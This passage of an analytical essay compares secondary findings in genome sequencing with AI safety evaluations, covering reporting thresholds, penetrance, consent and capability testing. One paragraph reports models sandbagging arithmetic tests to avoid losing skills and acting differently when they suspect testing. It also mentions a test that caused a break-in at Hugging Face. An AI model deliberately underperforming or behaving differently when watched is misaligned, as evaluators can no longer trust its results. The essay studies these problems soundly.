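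Savulescu has also defended a narrower duty. In *A Just Standard*, Graham, Hallowell and Savulescu (2021) argue that publicly funded brain researchers must look for incidental findings only where justice requires it, that is, where volunteers would otherwise lose care they would have received outside the study. In many cases, researchers would not have to search at all.

### What the searches found

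The 2013 dispute was largely about missing data, and some of the data now exist. In *Identification of Medically Actionable Secondary Findings in the 1000 Genomes*, Olfson, Cottrell and colleagues (2015) searched the 56 genes in public genome data from 1,092 people around the world. A database flagged 237 variants as disease-causing, and expert review cut these to 7. The team found 5 more by other means, bringing the total to 12 findings, in about 1% of the people, as the ACMG had predicted.

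Studies that used longer lists usually found more. Kostoulas, Sesse and colleagues (2025), in *Secondary Findings from Exome Sequencing of a Greek Cohort*, checked 81 genes in 280 people and found a reportable variant in 12 (4.3%). *Second-Tier Whole Exome Sequencing Following Abnormal Newborn Screening* reports findings in 5 of 118 Taiwanese babies (4.2%), and moving to the 84-gene list added no one. The rules for judging variants matter at least as much as the length of the list. In *Certain vs. uncertain actionable secondary findings*, a study of 500 Lebanese participants, 16.8% had a finding under the standard classification rules, but 6% did when the researchers counted only variants that a public database listed as clinically confirmed.

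The most detailed account of what happens next comes from England. Nolan, Buchanan and colleagues (2023), in *Secondary (additional) findings from the 100,000 Genomes Project*, followed a national project that sequenced people with rare diseases or cancer. In one region, 17,194 participants had agreed to a search of a short list of genes for cancer risk and inherited high cholesterol. The search turned up a new, confirmed finding in 157 of them (0.91%). The researchers then followed 89 adults for about a year:

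| | Cancer genes (57 people) | Cholesterol genes (32 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Already had a personal or family history that fit the finding | 35% | 88% |
| New evidence of disease after disclosure | 4 people, one with thyroid cancer | 6 people with high cholesterol |
| Main action taken | 11 chose surgery to reduce their risk | 13 started or restarted treatment |

The results for cholesterol are encouraging, since the treatment is usually a cheap pill. Most of the people with a cancer variant had no warning in their own or their family's history, so they probably would not have learned of it without the search. But the study had no comparison group and lasted only about a year, so it can't show that the surgery prevented any cancers. Experts downgraded one patient's *BRCA1* variant to "uncertain" after the patient had already seen surgical teams.

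Finding and disclosing these results cost £1.4 million in total, or £8,680 for each significant finding and roughly £80 for each person searched. These figures exclude all later scans, operations and tests of relatives. *Assessing the Costs and Cost-Effectiveness of Genomic Sequencing* warns that such follow-up may cost far more than the sequencing.

Serious distress seems to be uncommon. *Expectations, needs and mid-term outcomes in people accessing to secondary findings* describes a French study of 340 patients with undiagnosed developmental disorders, which followed families for up to a year after their results. The researchers saw no serious psychological problems, and families who received a finding were very satisfied. However, news of a disease that starts late in life could be a burden for families already coping with a rare one. These families had been very interested in the results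 beforehand, so their reactions are weak evidence of how people who would rather not know would react.

The critics were right that the search takes substantial work and produces many false leads, but the widespread distress they feared has not occurred so far. Nobody has yet shown how much longer or better people live because of the search. *Measuring disease likelihood in genomic ascertainment*, published more than a decade after the first list, notes that opinion papers on secondary findings are "innumerable" and that follow-up studies are few.

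### Fixed lists and open-ended tests of AI

A developer's safety framework resembles the ACMG list because evaluators check each major new model for the same listed dangers, whatever the model is for. OpenAI's framework, as revised in April 2025, also has criteria for inclusion similar to the ACMG's. A danger must be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do before, and either sudden or impossible to undo. Biological and chemical weapons, hacking and AI self-improvement met these criteria. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own list in September 2025.

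A fixed list of tasks makes results comparable. Anthropic could show how far Mythos Preview had moved beyond Opus 4.6 because both models had attempted the same tasks. But a fixed list misses whatever isn't on it. In open-ended testing, evaluators explore a model without a set list and follow up on whatever looks odd. They may find something new, but they can't easily compare two models or say when they have finished.

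The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, combines the two methods. Developers can sign it to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must assess their most advanced models for four named risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. They must also work out which other large-scale risks these models might pose. Their evaluations must include some open-ended testing for unexpected behavior, which goes further than anything the ACMG required of laboratories. However, this testing is meant to help the developer understand a risk it has already identified. The Code does not clearly require anyone to test without a particular risk in mind, though an evaluator exploring a model's hacking skills may notice something unrelated.

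OpenAI once came closer to promising to look for unexpected dangers. The first version of its framework, from December 2023, tracked four categories of risk and had a separate entry for "unknown unknowns". OpenAI said the list was almost certainly incomplete and promised a continual process for identifying new kinds of catastrophic risk. The April 2025 revision dropped this entry. It added "research categories" for dangers that OpenAI was watching but could not yet measure well, and OpenAI kept the option of adding more. That option is weaker than a promise to keep searching, but the loss was limited because the 2023 promise was mainly to follow the research, watch for misuse and reconsider the list, and it committed OpenAI to no particular tests.

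Genomics offers little guidance on searching for unknowns. The ACMG picked its genes from a catalog of about 20,000, and no such catalog exists for the abilities of an AI model. De Wert and colleagues want good evidence before anyone screens, and nobody can supply evidence about a danger that nobody has thought of. But they require that evidence because screening can harm the person screened, for example by leading to needless surgery. An unnecessary test of an AI model wastes money and may delay a product, which is a much smaller harm. Developers can therefore justify searching on weaker evidence than doctors can.

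Some of the searching also takes little extra work. The ACMG's best argument was that the data already existed, and the same is true of the records a model leaves behind during a test. Reading those records for surprises as well as for the score is the closest equivalent in AI testing to checking the whole X-ray. Before the break-in at Hugging Face, for example, OpenAI could have discovered the problem without a new test if someone had followed up the internet use that its staff noticed in May and checked the other test records for the same thing.

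### The reward for not testing

If the law required developers to report every dangerous ability they found but did not require them to look for any, a developer could comply by testing very little.

A simple model shows when this would happen. Let *p* be the chance that a model has some dangerous ability outside the usual list, and let *c* be the cost of a test that would reveal it. Finding the ability early saves the developer an amount *B*, perhaps by avoiding a scandal later. Reporting it costs the developer *R* in delays and extra protections. A developer that cares only about its own costs will run the test if

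*p* × (*B* − *R*) > *c*.

Suppose a test costs $100,000 and has a 5% chance of finding something, and early discovery would save the developer $5 million. With no duty to report, the test is worth $250,000 on average, so the developer runs it. If a reporting duty costs $4 million each time it applies, the test is worth only $50,000, less than it costs, and the developer skips it. If reporting costs more than early discovery saves, the developer won't run even a free test. The formula leaves out the harm to everyone else. The numbers are invented, but they show how a stricter reporting rule could leave the public knowing less.

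In genomics, Ross and colleagues pointed out that doctors usually face more legal risk for hiding a result than for revealing one the patient didn't want, so they have a strong incentive to disclose whatever they receive. The safest way for a laboratory to avoid awkward results is not to generate them, and British laboratories have official advice to do this.

The British approach is defensible in medicine because a laboratory that doesn't look leaves the patient no worse off. A developer that releases a model without looking may be exposing other people to a danger it created. Koplin and colleagues based their duty to search on the duty of easy rescue, which applies to bystanders and lapses when helping becomes too burdensome. A developer is closer to a drug company, and we don't excuse drug companies from safety testing even when the trials are expensive. The case for a duty to look is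 therefore stronger in AI than in genomics.

Developers sometimes look for results nobody asked about without being forced to, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. The results can bring publicity as well as trouble, and developers want to know what their product can do before customers or criminals find out. These motives are stronger for impressive or useful abilities, such as finding software flaws, than for an ability that would only embarrass the company.

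A duty to look would remove the advantage of not testing, but developers could still meet it with weak attempts to elicit capabilities. The ACMG's worry about false reassurance and its remedy both apply here, so a report that a model lacks some ability should also explain how hard the evaluators tried to elicit it.

Cost limits what anyone can demand of testers. Unlike a laboratory's check of 84 genes, a search for unknown abilities has no end point, so an evaluator who followed Koplin and colleagues' rule, to look for whatever you would have to report, could never stop. It would be more practical to require full tests for the listed dangers, a proper reading of the resulting records, and a fixed amount of open-ended testing before release, such as a set number of expert days. A small developer with a weak model should have to do less than a company at the frontier.

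Looking can also be dangerous. Reading a gene does not make it more harmful, but elicitation can involve training a model to be better at a dangerous task. If the model succeeds, the record of the test may contain usable instructions for causing harm. The test can also do damage directly, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face. For hacking, these risks are mostly a reason for stronger containment, since attackers will try to bring out the same skills whether or not the developer does. For an ability such as designing a new pathogen, evaluators should usually stop once the model has completed the hardest steps separately. By then the developer knows enough to add protections, and a complete design would mainly add the risk that someone steals it.

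## How certain and how serious a result must be before it is reported

*新研究首次阐述“平均”人类基因组预期特征，可基于遗传特征判定疾病风险* (张, 2026) describes a study, led by the University of Exeter, of almost a million people whose DNA and health records are held in two large research collections. According to the article, the average person has 1 to 3 rare variants known to cause serious genetic disease, and about 50 more whose effects nobody can yet judge. If laboratories reported all of these, everyone who had their genome sequenced would get dozens of warnings, most of them false alarms. Geneticists therefore need a standard for how sure they must be before they tell a patient about a variant. AI developers need one too, because tests for dangerous abilities often end without a clear answer.

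### Five classes of variant

Richards, Aziz and colleagues (2015), in *Standards and Guidelines for the Interpretation of Sequence Variants*, gave laboratories a scale with five classes. The probabilities in the table combine their definition of "likely" with limits that later work added:

| Class | Chance that the variant can cause disease |
|---|---|
| Pathogenic | Above 99% |
| Likely pathogenic | 90% to 99% |
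| Uncertain significance | 10% to 90% |
| Likely benign | 0.1% to 10% |
| Benign | Below 0.1% |

Laboratories place a variant on this scale by adding up evidence. A variant is judged more likely to be harmful if it appears in a sick child but in neither healthy parent, or if it damages the protein in an experiment, and less likely if many healthy people have it. *Re‐evaluation of missense variant classifications in NF2* compares the original rules with a points system that Tavtigian and colleagues later based on them. In that system, a variant starts with a 10% chance of being harmful, which is odds of 1 to 9, and each point multiplies the odds by about 2.08. Six points multiply them by 81, giving odds of 9 to 1, or 90%. Ten points bring the chance above 99%. *Germline genomic testing to assess the suitability of stem cell donors*, a commentary on clinical ethics, gives six points as the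 score at which doctors can act.

These numbers look more exact than they are. Richards and colleagues considered a points system but decided that it implied more precision than the science could support. They called their 90% threshold a "common, albeit arbitrary, definition". An international cancer agency was using 95%, but Richards and colleagues thought doctors and patients would accept slightly more error. *Piloting the Forthcoming ACMG/AMP/CAP/ClinGen Standards for Sequence Variant Classification* (Biesecker, Rehm and colleagues, 2026) describes a revised standard that does use points and was still in trials in March 2026.

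### When laboratories report an uncertain variant

For secondary findings, Lee and colleagues tell laboratories to report pathogenic and likely pathogenic variants in the listed genes, and never to report variants of uncertain significance in any gene.

Ordinary testing is more complicated. The ACMG's first general advice on it, *Points to consider for the reporting of variants of uncertain significance* (Mighton, Abu-El-Haija and colleagues, 2026), recommends reporting an uncertain variant if the patient's symptoms prompted the test and the variant could explain them. It generally recommends against reporting the variant if the patient has no symptoms and no family history of the disease.

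The same evidence about a variant can justify different levels of confidence in different people. For example, a piece of evidence might multiply the odds that a variant is harmful by nine. If a patient has a failing heart muscle and the variant is in a heart muscle gene, the chance that it is harmful might be 10% before considering the evidence and 50% afterwards. In a healthy person, the chance might start at 1%, and the same evidence would raise it to only 8%.

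Reporting a variant also lets a sick patient's doctor find out more about it, for example by testing the parents. ClinVar, a public database where laboratories share their classifications, has more than 4 million different variants, and for 78% of them only one laboratory has submitted a classification. Most have probably been found in only one person, so if that person's doctor never hears about the variant, nobody is likely to study it.

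The drawback is that many reports are inconclusive. About a third of reports from tests of many genes at once now include a variant whose effect on health is uncertain. When laboratories later reclassify such variants, they label 75% to 95% of them benign or likely benign. In the meantime, the patient may worry, or a doctor may mistake the variant for a diagnosis and give the wrong treatment. People whose ancestry is rare in genetic databases get more of these reports because laboratories have less data to compare their variants with.

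Mighton and colleagues want laboratories to split the uncertain class into low, middle and high, because a 15% chance and an 85% chance call for different responses. Some laboratories have done this for years. CAP Today's *Molecular pathology selected abstracts* reports that at four of them, variants in the high group changed class most often, at 10.2%. The ACMG's statement allows a few exceptions for this group. A laboratory could report a high-group variant to a healthy person, with prior education, explicit consent and counseling, if the disease is highly treatable or the variant might make a drug dangerously toxic.

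Patients seem to want more reported than this. Before writing the statement, the group surveyed 828 people in 43 countries, and respondents from patient organizations generally favored reporting uncertain variants in more situations than doctors and laboratory staff did. Only 36 such people responded, all recruited through advocacy groups, so this is weak evidence about patients in general. But it suggests that the right threshold is partly a question of values, which experts can't settle by studying variants.

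### A harmful variant and a sick person

The five classes measure whether a variant can cause disease, not its penetrance, which is the share of people with the variant who become ill. Doctors have often overestimated penetrance because they learned the risks from families with a lot of disease, as Ross and colleagues objected in 2013. The University of Exeter's *Large-scale population studies needed to reduce risks from newborn genome screening* gives the same warning about screening babies, and the Exeter researchers have been checking the older estimates against population data.

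A made-up example shows how big the error can be. Suppose a variant causes illness in 20% of the people who have it, and 1,000 families each have four such people. Doctors study a family only if at least two of its members are ill. By chance, about 180 families will qualify. They contain about 720 people with the variant, of whom 390 are ill, so the doctors will report a penetrance of 54% instead of 20%. Their counts are correct, but they left out the families in which nobody or only one person was ill.

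A second problem in real families is that relatives share other genes and often a way of life, which may make the variant more dangerous for them than for a stranger. The high estimate can therefore be right for the families in the study but too high for someone who learns about the variant by accident.

Suppose 1,000 people from the general population learn that they have a "likely pathogenic" variant of this kind, and that 90% of such classifications are correct. A doctor who relies on the family studies will expect 486 of them to fall ill (1,000 × 0.9 × 0.54), but the variant will make only 180 of them ill (1,000 × 0.9 × 0.2). The other 820 will have received a warning about a disease that the variant will never cause them.

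The early estimates for the tumor gene *SDHB* were off by even more. HealthDay's *Population penetrance of inherited retinal degeneration linked genotypes lower than expected* (2025) describes a similar result for inherited eye diseases, based on 317,964 participants in an American research program.

Harmful variants in *RET*, a gene on the ACMG list, can cause a rare thyroid cancer, which surgeons can prevent by removing the thyroid. *Expert consensus on the reporting and clinical follow up of individuals*, a British guideline, gives two estimates of the risk by age 75 in people who were not selected for illness: 2.2% among volunteers in UK Biobank and 19.3% among patients of the American health system Geisinger. If 1,000 people with such a variant all had the operation, between 807 and 978 of them would lose a thyroid that would not have developed this cancer by age 75. Nearly all the UK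 Biobank volunteers with such a variant had kept their thyroids, and they died at about the same rate as people without a variant.

The two estimates differ by a factor of nine, and it isn't obvious which one a doctor should use. Population studies correct the bias of family studies, but they have biases of their own. People who volunteer for research tend to be healthier than average, while patients of a health system may be sicker than average or get more scans.

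The Exeter team's figure of 1 to 3 disease-causing variants per person also needs careful interpretation, because it doesn't measure penetrance. Many genetic diseases develop only if both copies of a gene are damaged, so doctors would expect a person with one damaged copy to be healthy. The figure is still a good reason not to panic about a variant.

### No fixed penetrance, and a treatment that works

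The ACMG has refused to set a minimum penetrance for its list. Gordon, Lee and colleagues (2024) argue in *Consideration of disease penetrance in the selection of secondary findings gene-disease pairs* that any cutoff would be arbitrary because the data behind it are incomplete and biased. They also think the required penetrance should depend on the follow-up. A low penetrance may be enough for a harmless scan, but major surgery requires a higher one, because the people who would never have become ill could suffer more than the others gain.

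The ACMG's other main criterion is actionability, whether knowing a result allows someone to prevent or reduce the harm. Lee and colleagues applied it strictly to *ABCD1*, a gene whose variants can destroy the brain's white matter. Laboratories report a harmful variant in boys, who can benefit from an early transplant, but not in women with one damaged copy. These women mostly face a different condition, which causes stiffness and bladder problems and has no treatment that changes its course. The blood cancer gene *RUNX1* failed partly on actionability, since there was little evidence that regular blood counts help. The chance to join a clinical trial does not count as a treatment.

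### When a classification changes

A result can be right by the standards of the day and wrong a few years later. Harrison and Rehm (2019), in *Is ‘likely pathogenic’ really 90% likely?*, followed 571,850 classifications that laboratories submitted to ClinVar between January 2016 and July 2019. The laboratories changed only 0.79% of them in that time:

| Original class | Number | Share changed | Direction of the changes |
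|---|---|---|---|
| Pathogenic | 63,658 | 0.17% | All 110 toward benign |
| Likely pathogenic | 36,808 | 2.2% | 625 to pathogenic, 165 to uncertain, 6 to benign or likely benign |
| Uncertain | 272,581 | 0.95% | 657 toward pathogenic, 1,927 toward benign |

Whether a "likely pathogenic" variant really has a 90% chance of being pathogenic depends on how the 165 variants that moved to the uncertain class are eventually classified. Excluding those, 99.1% of the reclassified variants proved pathogenic. If they are reclassified the way other uncertain variants have been, the figure drops to 83.8%, which Harrison and Rehm regard as the worst case. Both figures cover only reclassified variants, which are not a random sample because laboratories usually re-examine a variant when it turns up in another patient or a doctor asks. Nobody knows how many of the remaining 97.8% would still be judged at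 least likely pathogenic if re-examined.

Studies of particular diseases found that 6.4% to 15% of variants changed class, a much higher share than in ClinVar. These studies included more variants from before 2016, when standards were looser. ClinVar may also miss some changes, because each laboratory has to update its own entries.

The ACMG encourages laboratories to update their reports when a patient's result changes, but doesn't require it. In deciding which patients to contact, Mighton and colleagues give the highest priority to those whose variants move out of the pathogenic or benign classes, because neither doctors nor patients expect such changes. A downgrade can be urgent if the patient is already talking to surgeons, as the patient with the *BRCA1* variant in the English study was.

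The objections are mostly practical. Rechecking old results takes staff time that often nobody pays for, patients move away or change doctors, and a researcher whose study has closed may have no permission to contact the participants. These are good reasons not to require laboratories to recheck every variant they have ever reported, especially as fewer than 1 in 100 changed over three and a half years. They are much weaker reasons for not reporting a change the laboratory has already made, because the expensive work of rechecking is done and the doctor may still be acting on the old result.

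### A rule for both fields

Geneticists and AI developers can both raise a false alarm or miss a real danger. A simple formula from standard decision theory shows how to balance these two errors, but neither field derived its thresholds from it.

Let *p* be the probability that the danger is real. Let *F* be the cost of a false alarm, and *M* the cost of a miss, meaning the harm that a report would have prevented. Reporting is a mistake only if the danger is not real, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *F*. Silence is a mistake only if the danger is real, so its expected cost is *p* × *M*. Reporting is the better choice when

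*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *F*,

which rearranges to

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

If a miss is 50 times worse than a false alarm, the threshold for reporting is 1/51, or about 2%. Conversely, a 90% threshold makes sense only if a false alarm is nine times worse than a miss.

The ACMG's rule is less biased toward silence than it looks, because its 90% threshold applies to the chance that a variant is pathogenic, not the chance that it will cause disease. If a variant is 90% likely to be pathogenic and has a penetrance of 20%, the chance that it will make this person ill is 18%. Reporting it makes sense as long as a miss is at least 4.6 times worse than a false alarm. That is a much more reasonable view than the one a 90% threshold for disease would imply, which is that a needless warning is nine times worse than a missed one. Hardly anyone thinks that about breast cancer.

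The formula also explains why Gordon and colleagues were right to reject a single minimum penetrance, since the threshold depends on the action being considered. For *RET*, using the American estimate of 19.3%, an operation is worthwhile if a missed cancer is more than about 4 times worse than a needless operation. Using the British estimate of 2.2%, a missed cancer has to be more than 44 times worse. Regular blood tests burden the patient far less than surgery, so they might be worthwhile under either estimate.

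The threshold also depends on actionability, because *M* includes only harm that somebody can prevent. For an untreatable disease, *M* is close to zero and the threshold approaches 100%. This may be too strict, since some people would want to know anyway so that they can plan their lives. If they are right, *M* should also include the value of planning.

The formula treats each warning separately, so it ignores the effect of sending many at once. A doctor who receives 50 uncertain variants for every patient will soon stop reading them, and Anthropic had the same worry about flooding software maintainers with unchecked bug reports. Each extra false alarm makes the true warnings less useful, so a low threshold works best when the number of possible warnings is small.

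### Test results that don't settle the question

When a model fails a test for a dangerous ability, the evaluator still has to ask whether the test was good enough. Suppose evaluators think there is a 20% chance that a model can plan a certain kind of attack, and that their elicitation would reveal the ability 70% of the time if it were there. The model fails. The chance that it has the ability anyway is

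(0.2 × 0.3) / (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8) ≈ 7%.

With a threshold of 2%, the developer should still act as if the danger were real. If the elicitation were good enough to reveal the ability 95% of the time, the same failure would leave only about a 1% chance that the model has the ability, and the developer would not need to act as if it did. The score is the same in both cases, so a developer can't interpret it without an honest estimate of how good its elicitation was. These estimates are currently largely guesswork.

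A high score can be ambiguous too. Evaluators can't let a model help someone build a real biological weapon, so they use substitutes such as written questions about laboratory work. A model might answer all of these correctly and still be of little use to someone with no laboratory experience.

Some models also recognize that they are being tested. In experiments published in December 2024 by Apollo Research, a testing organization, several models gave more wrong answers than usual after reading that a high score in arithmetic would lead to the removal of their arithmetic skills. In September 2025, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 often remarked during tests that the situation looked like a test. When its researchers suppressed the model's internal signs of this suspicion, it misbehaved somewhat more. In February 2026, Apollo gave no formal verdict on Claude Opus 4.6 because the model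 mentioned being tested so often that Apollo did not expect to learn much without a lot of further work.

A gene can't behave differently because a laboratory is reading it. Most of this evidence about models concerns how they behave rather than what they can do, and further training on a task can often bring out an ability that a model has but does not display. Still, the evidence means that evaluators should trust a low score less than they would if the model could not detect that it was being tested.

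### Safeguards for dangers nobody could rule out

Developers have sometimes acted on a danger before they could confirm it. The best-known early case is Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025. Anthropic had asked small groups of people to write plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had the model scored 63%. Anthropic said it could no longer clearly rule out that the model had crossed its danger threshold, as it had for earlier models. Without concluding that the model had crossed it, Anthropic added stronger protections against theft and against misuse for weapons, and said it might remove them if further tests were reassuring.

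OpenAI made the same kind of decision in July 2025 about the biological knowledge of ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can operate a computer, and in February 2026 about the hacking skills of GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. In both cases it said it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the relevant threshold.

This is the opposite of what geneticists do with an uncertain variant in a healthy person. Under the formula, both approaches may be right. A laboratory's false alarm may lead to surgery on a healthy patient, while a developer's mostly means extra computing costs and some annoyed customers. In early 2025 Anthropic reported that one version of its misuse filters raised the model's refusal rate on ordinary requests by 0.38 percentage points and the cost of running it by about 24%. That's a real expense, but it is tiny compared with the harm from a biological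 attack, so a probability well under 2% could justify it.

"We could not rule it out" is about as vague as "uncertain significance". It could mean a 3% chance or a 60% chance, and outsiders can't tell which. Developers could copy Mighton and colleagues and divide their uncertain results into low, middle and high. Even a rough range would help governments and other developers decide how seriously to take a warning, and outsiders could check it against later tests.

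The events of 2026 show that different responses need different thresholds. Anthropic's 24-hour review of Claude Mythos Preview cost so little that a vague suspicion was enough to justify it. OpenAI's staff had a similar choice after the June 27 alert, before the break-in at Hugging Face, and let the tests continue. If we guess that a pause would have cost $50,000 and a break-in $10 million, pausing was the better choice if more than 1 in 200 such alerts was real. The staff did not know that a break-in would follow, and they may have seen many false alerts before. But it is hard to find plausible numbers that make a short pause the worse choice.

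The cryptography warnings of December 2026 are harder to judge, because outsiders do not know how serious the weaknesses are or how soon anyone could exploit them. Telling operators to replace their systems faster was still reasonable. They would have had to replace them eventually, so a false alarm would only make them do it earlier than necessary, while failing to warn them could permanently expose secrets. Telling the public to expect a disaster would have needed much stronger evidence.

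A developer that sets its own threshold has an incentive to set it too high. False alarms cause it delays and lost sales, while most of the harm from a miss falls on other people. If it counts only its own losses in the formula, *M* shrinks and the threshold rises. A laboratory that misses a variant doesn't suffer the disease either, but it has much less to lose from reporting one.

### Testing again after release

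A genetic variant stays the same while scientists learn more about it, but a released model can become more dangerous even if nobody changes it, because people invent better prompts and tools for it. If a much better tool appears a year after release, test results that were accurate on release day will be badly out of date.

Developers therefore need to retest released models, much as laboratories need to recheck old variants. Anthropic's October 2024 framework called for a new assessment after six months' worth of improvements in further training and elicitation. The case for rechecking is stronger in AI than in genetics because a developer has a handful of models to retest, rather than hundreds of thousands of variants, and has good reason to expect the results to change, usually for the worse.

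The developer's options after a bad result depend on how it released the model. If the developer runs the model on its own computers, it can add filters, cut off certain users or withdraw the model. Some companies instead publish a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, so that anyone can download and run it. The developer can't recall these copies and often can't tell who has them, like a laboratory that reported a result to thousands of patients without recording their names. Users can also remove the safeguards.

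The threshold before release should depend on whether the developer can correct a miss afterward. Suppose a miss that nobody could correct would be 50 times as bad as a false alarm, but the developer of a hosted model would notice and fix the problem after a tenth of the harm. For the hosted model, a miss is 5 times as bad as a false alarm, so the threshold is 1/6, or about 17%. For published weights, it stays at about 2%. The same ambiguous result could justify releasing a model on the company's own servers but holding back its weights.

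OpenAI followed some of this reasoning with gpt-oss, a pair of models whose weights it published in August 2025. It had delayed the release for more safety tests, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, noted that published weights can't be recalled. Before the release, OpenAI trained a version of the larger model to be as good as possible at biology and hacking, as a malicious user might. Even this version did not reach the company's danger threshold. The test was better evidence of safety than a low score from the ordinary model would have been, but it could cover only the training methods OpenAI knew about in 2025, and people can keep improving their copies indefinitely.

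## Consent given in advance for unknown results

A patient may not want to hear a result even if it is certain, serious and treatable. Doctors normally find this out beforehand through informed consent, in which they explain what a test could show and what might follow, and the patient agrees or refuses. This works well for a single gene. A woman considering a *BRCA1* test can think in advance about whether she would want surgery if the result were bad. She can't be prepared in the same way for whole-genome sequencing, because nobody can list everything it might reveal.

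Even a partial explanation of possible findings takes a long time. *Informed Consent for Return of Incidental/Secondary Findings In Genomic Research* (Appelbaum, 2014) presents a survey of 234 American genetics researchers about what participants should hear before they decide. Of these, 92% wanted to explain what a finding could mean for relatives, 86% data security, and 64% what would happen to findings that matter to relatives if the participant died. Appelbaum concluded that an ordinary consent conversation was too short to convey all this. To make sure the participants it interviewed were well informed, his own team showed them a 30-minute video and then gave them 30 to 120 minutes with a counselor.

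### How clinics and researchers ask

Sherman Elias, an obstetrician, and George Annas, a health lawyer, proposed "generic consent" for genetic testing in 1994, before anyone could sequence a patient's genome. The doctor describes the kinds of disorder the tests can find and the problems they share, such as the chance of bad news about an untreatable disease, rather than going through every disorder. The patient then considers the tests as a group.

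Consent by category goes further by letting the patient accept some groups of findings and refuse others. The ACMG's original list of 57 genes would have suited this, because it had only three groups: 24 genes for cancers and other tumors, 31 for heart and blood vessel disease, and 2 for dangerous reactions to anesthetics. A counselor who spent five minutes on each gene would need almost five hours, while ten minutes on each group would take half an hour. But the groups are rough. A patient who agrees to hear about "cancer" may be picturing an extra scan every year, and then learn that her doctors suggest removing her ovaries.

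For research studies, Appelbaum and his colleagues compared four models:

| Model | How it works | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional consent | The researcher explains incidental findings when the person joins | The person knows what to expect before joining | It lengthens an already long process, and people may change their minds later |
| Staged consent | The researcher mentions findings briefly at the start and gives details if one turns up | The person decides about a real result, in her current circumstances | Getting back in touch is expensive and may itself give the news away |
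| Mandatory return | The person accepts a fixed list of results as a condition of joining | Everyone's duties are clear | The only way to refuse is to stay out |
| Outsourcing | The researcher hands over the raw data, and the person finds someone to interpret it | It costs the researcher little | People may never learn of a dangerous variant, especially if they can't pay for help |

A reply, *Have We Asked Too Much of Consent?* (2014), objected that the original paper had skipped the basic question of how much consent can accomplish. That's a fair criticism of traditional and staged consent, which both assume that a person with enough information can make a good decision about her whole genome. Mandatory return assumes much less, since experts choose which results to return and she decides only whether to take part.

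If researchers using staged consent call only the participants in whose DNA they found something, a participant who would have refused the finding still learns that it exists. Researchers could make a call less informative by also calling people without findings. With nine such calls for every call about a finding, a person who was called would have only a 10% chance of having one, but the researchers would have to make ten times as many calls.

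*Evaluation of a two-step model of opportunistic genomic screening* (Martyn, Lee and colleagues, 2024) describes a pilot service in Melbourne that waited until patients had the results of their diagnostic test, then offered 200 of them a search of 58 other genes. The laboratory analyzed those genes only if the patient agreed, so no one saw these additional results for patients who declined. A French medical society suggests a different order for cancer genes, in which the laboratory searches during the diagnostic test and the patient confirms or refuses disclosure when the results are ready. In a pilot of a similar system, health professionals several times learned something medically important that the patient had chosen not to hear.

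Many people who work in the field favor asking for consent twice. In *Perspectives of researchers, science policy makers and research ethics committee members*, a survey about African genomics research, 77% of respondents wanted consent at enrollment and again when a relevant finding appears. *Implementation of genomics in medical practice to deliver precision medicine* describes a program in Singapore that does this. Participants first agree in general to the return of results, and later consent separately to the clinical test that confirms a particular variant.

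The remaining option is consent that people can change whenever they like. *Towards a Design Toolkit of Informed Consent Models Across Fields* uses the term "dynamic consent" for systems, usually online, that tell people about new uses of their data and let them adjust their preferences. *Secondary findings in hereditary cancer genes after germline genetic testing* (Avsec, Blatnik and Krajc, 2025) reports that French guidelines give patients a simpler version, the right to revoke an earlier agreement to receive secondary findings. This right only helps people who know how to use it. *Opening the “black box” of informed consent appointments for genome sequencing* reports observations of 21 staff members at appointments in England's 100,000 Genomes Project. Of these, 19 told participants that they could choose whether to receive secondary findings, but only 8 explained how to change that choice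 later.

People who decline to receive incidental findings can still usefully change their minds while the laboratory keeps the data and the disease has not yet developed. Those who agree to receive them can no longer change their minds once someone tells them the result.

### The dispute of 2013 and 2014

In a 2012 policy, the ACMG told laboratories to let patients decline secondary findings. A year later, under its new rule, patients who objected could only refuse sequencing altogether. The working group behind the rule thought that proper counseling about every gene would take too long, and that doctors have a duty to prevent serious harm. It admitted that some people would see the rule as a violation of the "right not to know".

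The criticism came quickly, and in April 2013 the ACMG board approved a clarification confirming that patients could not opt out of the laboratory's report to their doctor. ACMG argued that failing to report a nearly certain and preventable disaster "would be unethical". Patients would have some choice, but only after the laboratory had told their doctor, who would know their wishes and circumstances and decide with them what to do with the report.

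By early May, GenomeWeb (2013) had reported that two testing companies, GeneDx and Ambry, would adopt the list but let patients decline it.

At the end of May, Susan Wolf, a law professor, joined Annas and Elias in the best-known attack on the rule. They argued that informed consent is a legal requirement, which a society of geneticists has no authority to waive. Doctors may test without consent when an unconscious patient could die, but a planned genome test is not an emergency. Patients had long been able to refuse a *BRCA1* test, and some have good reasons. A man dying of one cancer, for example, may see no point in learning about his risk of another. If the ACMG feared lawsuits over undisclosed results, it could tell doctors to record the patient's refusal. The three also pointed out that nobody had shown counseling to be impractical, because the ACMG hadn't considered generic consent,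 which was available.

Defenders of the rule replied that sequencing is a single test and that checking the listed genes is part of doing it well. Patients can refuse the test, but choosing which genes to check takes professional expertise. Most American states don't require special consent for genetic tests. In rare cases, a doctor and a determined patient could still agree to depart from the rule and record their decision.

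The argument that sequencing is a single test is weak, because a laboratory has to do separate work to check each listed gene. The plan for doctor and patient to decide together also had a practical problem. *The Continuing Evolution of Ethical Standards for Genomic Sequencing in Clinical Care* (Wolf, 2017) points out that American patients have a legal right to see their medical records and, since 2014, have been able to get laboratory reports directly. A doctor could hardly withhold a dangerous variant once it was in the file. For patients to have a real choice, they had to be asked before the laboratory looked for such variants.

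When the ACMG surveyed its members in early 2014, Wolf reports, 80.7% agreed that patients should be able to opt out of the analysis. On March 27 the board voted to recommend an opt-out. According to ACMG's *Recent Activities of The American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics* (2014), the board also moved the discussion to the time when the sample is sent to the laboratory.

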